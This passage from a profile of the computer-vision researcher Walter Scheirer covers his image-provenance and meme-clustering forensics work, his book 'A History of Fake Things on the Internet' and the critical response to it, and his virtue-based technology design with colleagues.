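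It is also uncertain how much human data would help newer models. The transformer, the newest type of network in the manuscript study, had the largest gain on Latin, so the benefit isn't limited to older designs. But all these experiments used networks that are small by the standards of 2026. A model already trained on far more images may gain less from a few thousand human reaction times.

### Learning at the edge

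In 2020 Scheirer received a National Science Foundation CAREER award, which supports early-career faculty who combine research with teaching. He was one of nine winners at Notre Dame that year, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Notre Dame faculty receive highly competitive NSF early career awards*. His project, "Learning at the Edge: An Extreme Value Theory for Visual Recognition", combined his work on human vision with the statistics behind his open set methods. Welding writes in *Scheirer receives 2020 NSF Early Career Development Award* that the project aimed to develop biologically inspired models of recognition, with possible uses in self-driving cars and technology for disabled people. Scheirer also planned workshops for researchers and graduate students, and research projects for undergraduate courses.

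The "edge" in the title is the boundary between categories. In many psychological models, people compare a new object with a typical member of each category or with the examples they remember. An extreme value model instead focuses on the examples nearest the boundary, as the Extreme Value Machine does. For instance, a person learning to tell short lines from long ones might pay most attention to the longest "short" line and the shortest "long" one.

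In *Extreme Value Theory for Modeling Category Decision Boundaries in Visual Recognition*, Huang, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on people. Participants learned two categories of vertical lines, with a gap between the categories' lengths, and then classified lines from the gap. Their judgments shifted when the researchers changed the training lines from evenly spread lengths to sets with more examples in the tails, or with longer tails. A Weibull model predicted the shift better than the alternatives. A second experiment, with computer-generated faces that gradually changed from one into another, gave a similar result.

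Huang and Scheirer presented the study, which they wrote with Deeksha Arun and Boult, as a poster at a vision science meeting in May 2025. The study supports the view that people use extreme examples when they draw category boundaries. This claim differs from the one in the earlier experiments, since a model can predict human judgments well without making a classifier more accurate.

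## Image forensics, internet fakes and technology ethics

While Scheirer's group was timing people as they read manuscripts, it was also building media forensics tools, which determine whether and how someone altered an image, video or recording. This work led him to study internet memes, which changed his mind about how dangerous fakes are.

### Tracing where an altered image came from

Forensic programs can often detect edits to a photograph. Provenance analysis goes further and traces which images the altered one came from, and in what order. In *Image Provenance Analysis at Scale*, Moreira, Bharati and colleagues (2018) mention a false story from 2016 about pre-marked ballots in Ohio. The story's photograph was an existing picture that the forger had flipped and partly blacked out, so anyone who found the original could show how the forger made the fake.

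Daniel Moreira, then a postdoctoral researcher at Notre Dame, developed the system with Scheirer, Rocha and six others. In a typical composite, one image supplies the background and others supply small objects pasted into it. The source of the background is fairly easy to find, but an ordinary image search often misses the source of a small object because the rest of that image looks nothing like the composite.

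The program therefore describes each image by 5,000 small patches instead of as a whole. It chooses half of them for being distinctive and spreads the other half across the image to cover smooth areas such as skin. Each patch in the questioned image counts as a vote for the images with the most similar patches. The program then sets aside near-copies of the questioned image and searches again with the remaining results, which can lead to the source of a source.

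Next it compares the retrieved images in pairs. It counts matching patches only if their positions fit a single shift, rotation and change of size, and it drops images with few such matches. Starting from the questioned image and following only the strong matches reduces the number of comparisons. With 50 retrieved images, 40 of them irrelevant, the researchers report 795 comparisons instead of 1,275, though their formula gives 495.

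The result is a graph with an arrow from each image to those made from it. To choose the direction of an arrow, the program adjusts the position and colors of image A to match image B, measures how well the two agree, and then tries the reverse. If A can be matched to B better than B to A, A probably came first. This can work because many edits destroy information. For example, it's much harder to recover the colors of a photograph than to turn it gray.

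The researchers tested the search on 65 images from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), hiding the related images among more than a million others. On average, the top 50 results included 90.7 percent of the related images, compared with 60.9 percent for an earlier system. Repeating the search added less than 3 percentage points and took four times as long.

The graphs were much less accurate. When the program did the whole job, its F-measure (where 1 is perfect) was 0.85 for including the right images but only 0.35 for drawing the right arrows. The researchers also tested the graph-building alone by giving the program perfect lists of related images. The table shows its F-measures for the links, with a column for each of two ways of building the graph.

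| Source of the images | Links, ignoring direction | Links, with direction |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | 0.256 | 0.124 |
| Composites by a professional artist | 0.218 | 0.102 |
| Reddit "Photoshop battles" | 0.156 | 0.037 |

In a Photoshop battle, Reddit users compete to alter the same photograph for comic effect. Sometimes only a joke connects two entries, such as replacing a person with someone who looks similar, so the images may have few pixels in common. An investigator could use the program to gather related images but would still have to work out most of their history. Searching has since become less of an obstacle. The pipeline in *Efficient and Accurate Image Provenance Analysis* (2025), by other researchers, takes about 2.3 seconds per analysis with 10 million images.

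DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory funded Moreira and colleagues' work through DARPA's Media Forensics program, or MediFor. Edward Delp of Purdue led the team of universities that included Notre Dame, according to Purdue's *Media Forensics Integrity Analytics*. In its description of the program, DARPA acknowledged that many manipulations are benign, "performed for fun or for artistic value", but it was concerned about propaganda and misinformation. DARPA has also funded Notre Dame researchers through a program called Semantic Forensics. Moreira explains in *SemaFor* that this project tries to determine who made a manipulated item and why, and that his team works on documents such as scientific papers.

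### Memes in Indonesia's 2019 election

In *Automatic Discovery of Meme Genres with Diverse Appearances* (2020), Theisen, Brogan and colleagues adapted the patch-matching search to group related memes. Grouping memes is more useful than proving that someone edited them, because the editing is usually obvious. Scheirer worked on the study with Tim Weninger, a colleague in his department who specializes in disinformation.

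The researchers chose Indonesia because it is a large democracy where many people are new to the internet. In April 2019 President Joko Widodo defeated Prabowo Subianto with more than 55 percent of the vote. Subianto's party alleged fraud, and at least six people died in the protests that followed. The researchers gathered 174,328 images from Twitter and 1,851,411 from Instagram, covering the year to 31 May 2019. CekFakta, an Indonesian fact-checking organization, helped them choose which hashtags and accounts to follow.

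The program used a random tenth of the images as search queries and linked each one to its 100 best matches. A clustering algorithm then divided this network into 7,691 groups. Two images could end up in the same group even if they had nothing in common, as long as both resembled a third image.

To check whether the groups made sense, the researchers showed people four images from one group and an "impostor" from another. The 1,838 participants, recruited online, picked out the impostor 51 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. Theisen and colleagues concluded that most groups had a recognizable theme, but the average score doesn't show this. If people always spotted the impostor in coherent groups and guessed in the rest, only about 39 percent of the groups would be coherent. However, most participants knew little about Indonesia and may have missed themes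 that Indonesians would recognize.

The comparison with other methods is more convincing. On a smaller set of 44,612 images, two methods that compare whole images each put about 95 percent of them into a single group. One of these methods had a higher average score on the impostor test than the new method, 81 percent against 62, but mainly because its other groups were tiny sets of near-copies. When the researchers gave large groups more weight, its score fell to 27 percent, while the new method's fell only to 57. The new method had more trouble with Reddit's Photoshop battles, where it put nearly half of the images in one group and people found the impostor in that group only 3 percent of the time.

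Students then labelled the Indonesian groups by hand. Nearly 10 percent of the images showed a finger dipped in ink. Voters had posted these images to show that they had voted. The researchers called this celebration of democracy "unexpected and encouraging". They also found messages from regional police forces warning people about fake news. About a fifth of the images were advertisements, including many for "Super Grow Up", a supplement that supposedly makes adults taller. Widodo's supporters had made a meme about a geographical blunder by Subianto.

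The most worrying group contained photographs of vote tallies, which Subianto's supporters shared as evidence of fraud. The researchers couldn't tell whether anyone had altered the photographs. They inferred from the size of the protests that many Indonesians believed the pictures, but people could have protested for other reasons.

### From "the disinformation age" to "memes all the way down"

The University of Notre Dame presented the study as a step toward a security tool. In its announcement, *Early warning system being built to fight disinformation online*, Scheirer said, "The disinformation age is here." He asked readers to imagine a fake video made to set one world leader against another. The planned system would flag manipulated content and warn journalists and election monitors in real time. Speed was still a problem, according to the announcement. The study's program handled about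 10,000 images an hour, so two million would take more than eight days on a single computer.

It was also more alarming than the paper. It described campaigns intended to "incite violence", while the paper reported campaigns to influence the election, with many examples that were friendly, funny or commercial. DARPA, the Air Force Research Laboratory and the U.S. Agency for International Development (USAID) funded the study, and the paper also credits the Army Research Lab. Researchers in peace studies were interested in early warning too. According to Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, Scheirer and Weninger described the system in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* with Michael Yankoski, a doctoral candidate in theology and peace studies. In early 2021 Scheirer and Yankoski discussed it again on a Kroc Institute podcast, *AI, Social Media, and Mass Violence Prevention*, whose summary calls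 manipulated political memes "an important source of disinformation".

Weninger continued to look for warning signs. The AAU, an association of research universities, reports that he and others found a rapid increase in propaganda on Telegram before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He called such campaigns "precursors to an eruption of violence". But one invasion isn't enough evidence to tell how often propaganda surges without a war following.

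Scheirer's emphasis changed. He once asked his students to search the internet for videos altered with AI, and the results surprised him. It was "memes all the way down", he said in Nautilus' *Stop Worrying About Deepfakes* (2023). (A deepfake is a video, image or recording in which AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't.) Most of the videos were jokes, such as Nicolas Cage inserted into films he wasn't in. This is suggestive evidence, but the search could only find videos that someone had recognized as altered, so it would have missed any successful deceptions.

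### *A History of Fake Things on the Internet*

Scheirer's book *A History of Fake Things on the Internet* came out at the end of 2023, after his fellowship on visual media and trust. He argues that most online fakes are a form of storytelling and that people have always told stories this way. He borrows the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's idea that people live in two timelines at once, the physical world and a cycle of shared myths. Myths help a community think through contradictions that facts alone don't resolve.

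Scheirer uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definitions to distinguish myths from lies and bullshit. A liar tries to deceive someone for a specific purpose, while a bullshitter doesn't care what is true. A myth belongs to a whole community and connects its members. Scheirer thinks memes are usually myths, because they are too creative and meaningful to be bullshit and rarely have the limited, immediate aim of a lie.

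His historical evidence includes Greek pottery, which craftsmen mass-produced and often decorated with comic versions of well-known stories. One jug shows an owl armed for war as the goddess Athena. Scheirer compares it to a meme of a Shiba Inu dog dressed as Darth Vader. In a later chapter, he finds that people have altered photographs since the nineteenth century for much the same reasons as today, and that they usually intended viewers to notice.

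Scheirer also criticizes his own field, writing that media forensics specialists invented many of the methods for hiding evidence of tampering and relied on mythmaking of their own to raise alarm. Forensics specialists and the developers of image-editing software had close ties from the beginning. Delp, who led the MediFor team, had been Thomas Knoll's academic adviser before Knoll left his doctoral program to market what became Photoshop.

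Scheirer accepts that the same software serves artists and deceivers, and he proposes judging a fake by its message rather than by whether someone altered it. In an interview with IEEE Spectrum, he said the Trump campaign succeeded in 2016 by making serious political messages look like parody. He also compared the QAnon conspiracy movement to hackers who had learned that reporters would repeat a sensational story if it was plausible enough. But he thought much of what people take for misinformation is satire that outsiders haven't understood.

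The word "most" is the weakest part of Scheirer's case, because pots and memes can show that people like making fakes for fun, but not what share of today's fakes are made for fun or how often people believe them. He acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the internet is fake.

### Reviews and recent evidence

The book's optimism persuaded some critics. Stanford University Press' *Links for A History of Fake Things on the Internet* includes *The New Yorker*'s list of the best books of 2023. Wendy Grossman, who has written about computers and privacy since 1991, was sympathetic in netwars' *A History of Fake Things on the Internet* (2024). She agreed that fakes fool people mainly when a medium is new, and that people learn, but she objected that Scheirer overlooks waste. He is encouraged that new tools can expose scientific papers with faked data, but by then the public has paid for the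 research and other scientists may have built on it.

Dent (2024), in *Internet Imagination Running Amok*, thought Scheirer was too cheerful about real harm. Dent pointed to the gunman who believed the Pizzagate conspiracy theory, the storming of the U.S. Capitol, and people who died after believing falsehoods about COVID-19. His best example is the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in New Zealand in 2019 and left a manifesto full of online in-jokes. The killer was an insider who understood the humor and was writing for other insiders, so knowing that something is a joke doesn't make it safe.

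Scheirer had partly anticipated this. As Dent notes, the book discusses the plot to kidnap Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, and describes such drastic action as rare. In the IEEE Spectrum interview, Scheirer asked whether the fault lies with the technology or with the people who misuse it. But Scheirer is mostly arguing about how many fakes are harmful, while Dent is arguing about how much harm a few can do, so both could be right. A government deciding what to do about fakes would need to know both. Dent's examples are mainly false stories, however, so they count for less against Scheirer's view of altered images.

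Scheirer told Nautilus in December 2023 that people had worried since 2017 about a deepfake video swinging an election or setting off political violence, but "none of that has transpired". Within a year, a U.S. telecom company had agreed to pay $1 million over robocalls with a fake Joe Biden voice. The robocalls were plainly an attempt to deceive, but they aren't evidence that a fake has changed the result of an election.

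More recent evidence is mixed. Hany Farid, a forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that half of widely viewed internet content is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. This is consistent with Scheirer's claim that nearly everything people share on social media has been altered in some way. But Farid also says in Here & Now's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) that deepfakes now evade tools he built to detect them. This is a problem for Scheirer's historical argument, which depends on viewers usually being able to tell that something has changed. Viewers are less likely to notice changes that an expert's software can't detect.

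*Are you sure that Kimmel clip was real?* (Veltman, 2026) reports on fake clips of late-night television hosts, which are easier to make than other deepfakes and potentially more disruptive. The clips are also hard to classify, since a made-up joke attributed to a real comedian may be both satire and deception. Mike Masnick of Techdirt takes a view closer to Scheirer's, writing in August 2026 that the European Union's AI Act is aimed at "a threat that never really materialized".

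Scheirer was right that much of what people made with these tools would be jokes, but his confidence that viewers will recognize fakes seems less justified than it did in 2023. Fakes can also do harm without deceiving anyone, for example when a fake sexual image humiliates the person it shows.

### Catholic social teaching and design patterns

Scheirer told IEEE Spectrum that the key question about online storytelling is, "Are you going to do it in a virtuous way?" The question comes from virtue ethics, a tradition that starts from what kind of person one should become rather than from rules or the consequences of each act. His version draws on Catholic social teaching, the Church's doctrine about how people should live together. He told Nautilus that "the idea of community" connects this teaching to the hackers he admired as a teenager.

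In 2024 Louisa Conwill, Megan Levis and Scheirer published *Virtue in Virtual Spaces*, which applies Catholic social teaching to technology, especially social media. They organize it around eight principles: the dignity of human life; family, community and participation; rights and responsibilities; special concern for the poor; the dignity of work; solidarity; subsidiarity; and care for creation.

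Designers can't tell from principles this broad what to put on a screen. Conwill, Levis and colleagues (2025) tried to address this in *Design Patterns for the Common Good*, written with Karla Badillo-Urquiola for CHI, a major conference on how people use computers. They proposed expressing virtues as design patterns, which are reusable solutions to common design problems. Software engineers already use patterns to share methods that work, so the format is familiar to the people who would apply it.

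In the method, called Virtue-Guided Technology Design, the designer first asks what each virtue means for a particular technology, then looks for features that put it into practice. Subsidiarity, for instance, is the principle that the smallest group able to make a decision should make it. On a social network, this could mean letting each community write and enforce its own rules, with the company stepping in only when the community can't cope. A designer who doesn't share the Catholic faith could still use such a pattern, or start from the virtues of another tradition.

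Conwill and colleagues present their patterns for social media as a proof of concept. Designers and researchers can judge whether a pattern expresses the virtue behind it, but testing whether it makes people behave better would require comparing users with and without it. The researchers also left out the parts of the eight principles that concern how companies are organized, so the patterns don't directly address a company's reasons for rejecting them, such as earning more from advertising when people keep scrolling.

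A related paper, *Bringing Religious Values Into Design* (2025), examines how theologians and engineers interpret the same patterns differently.
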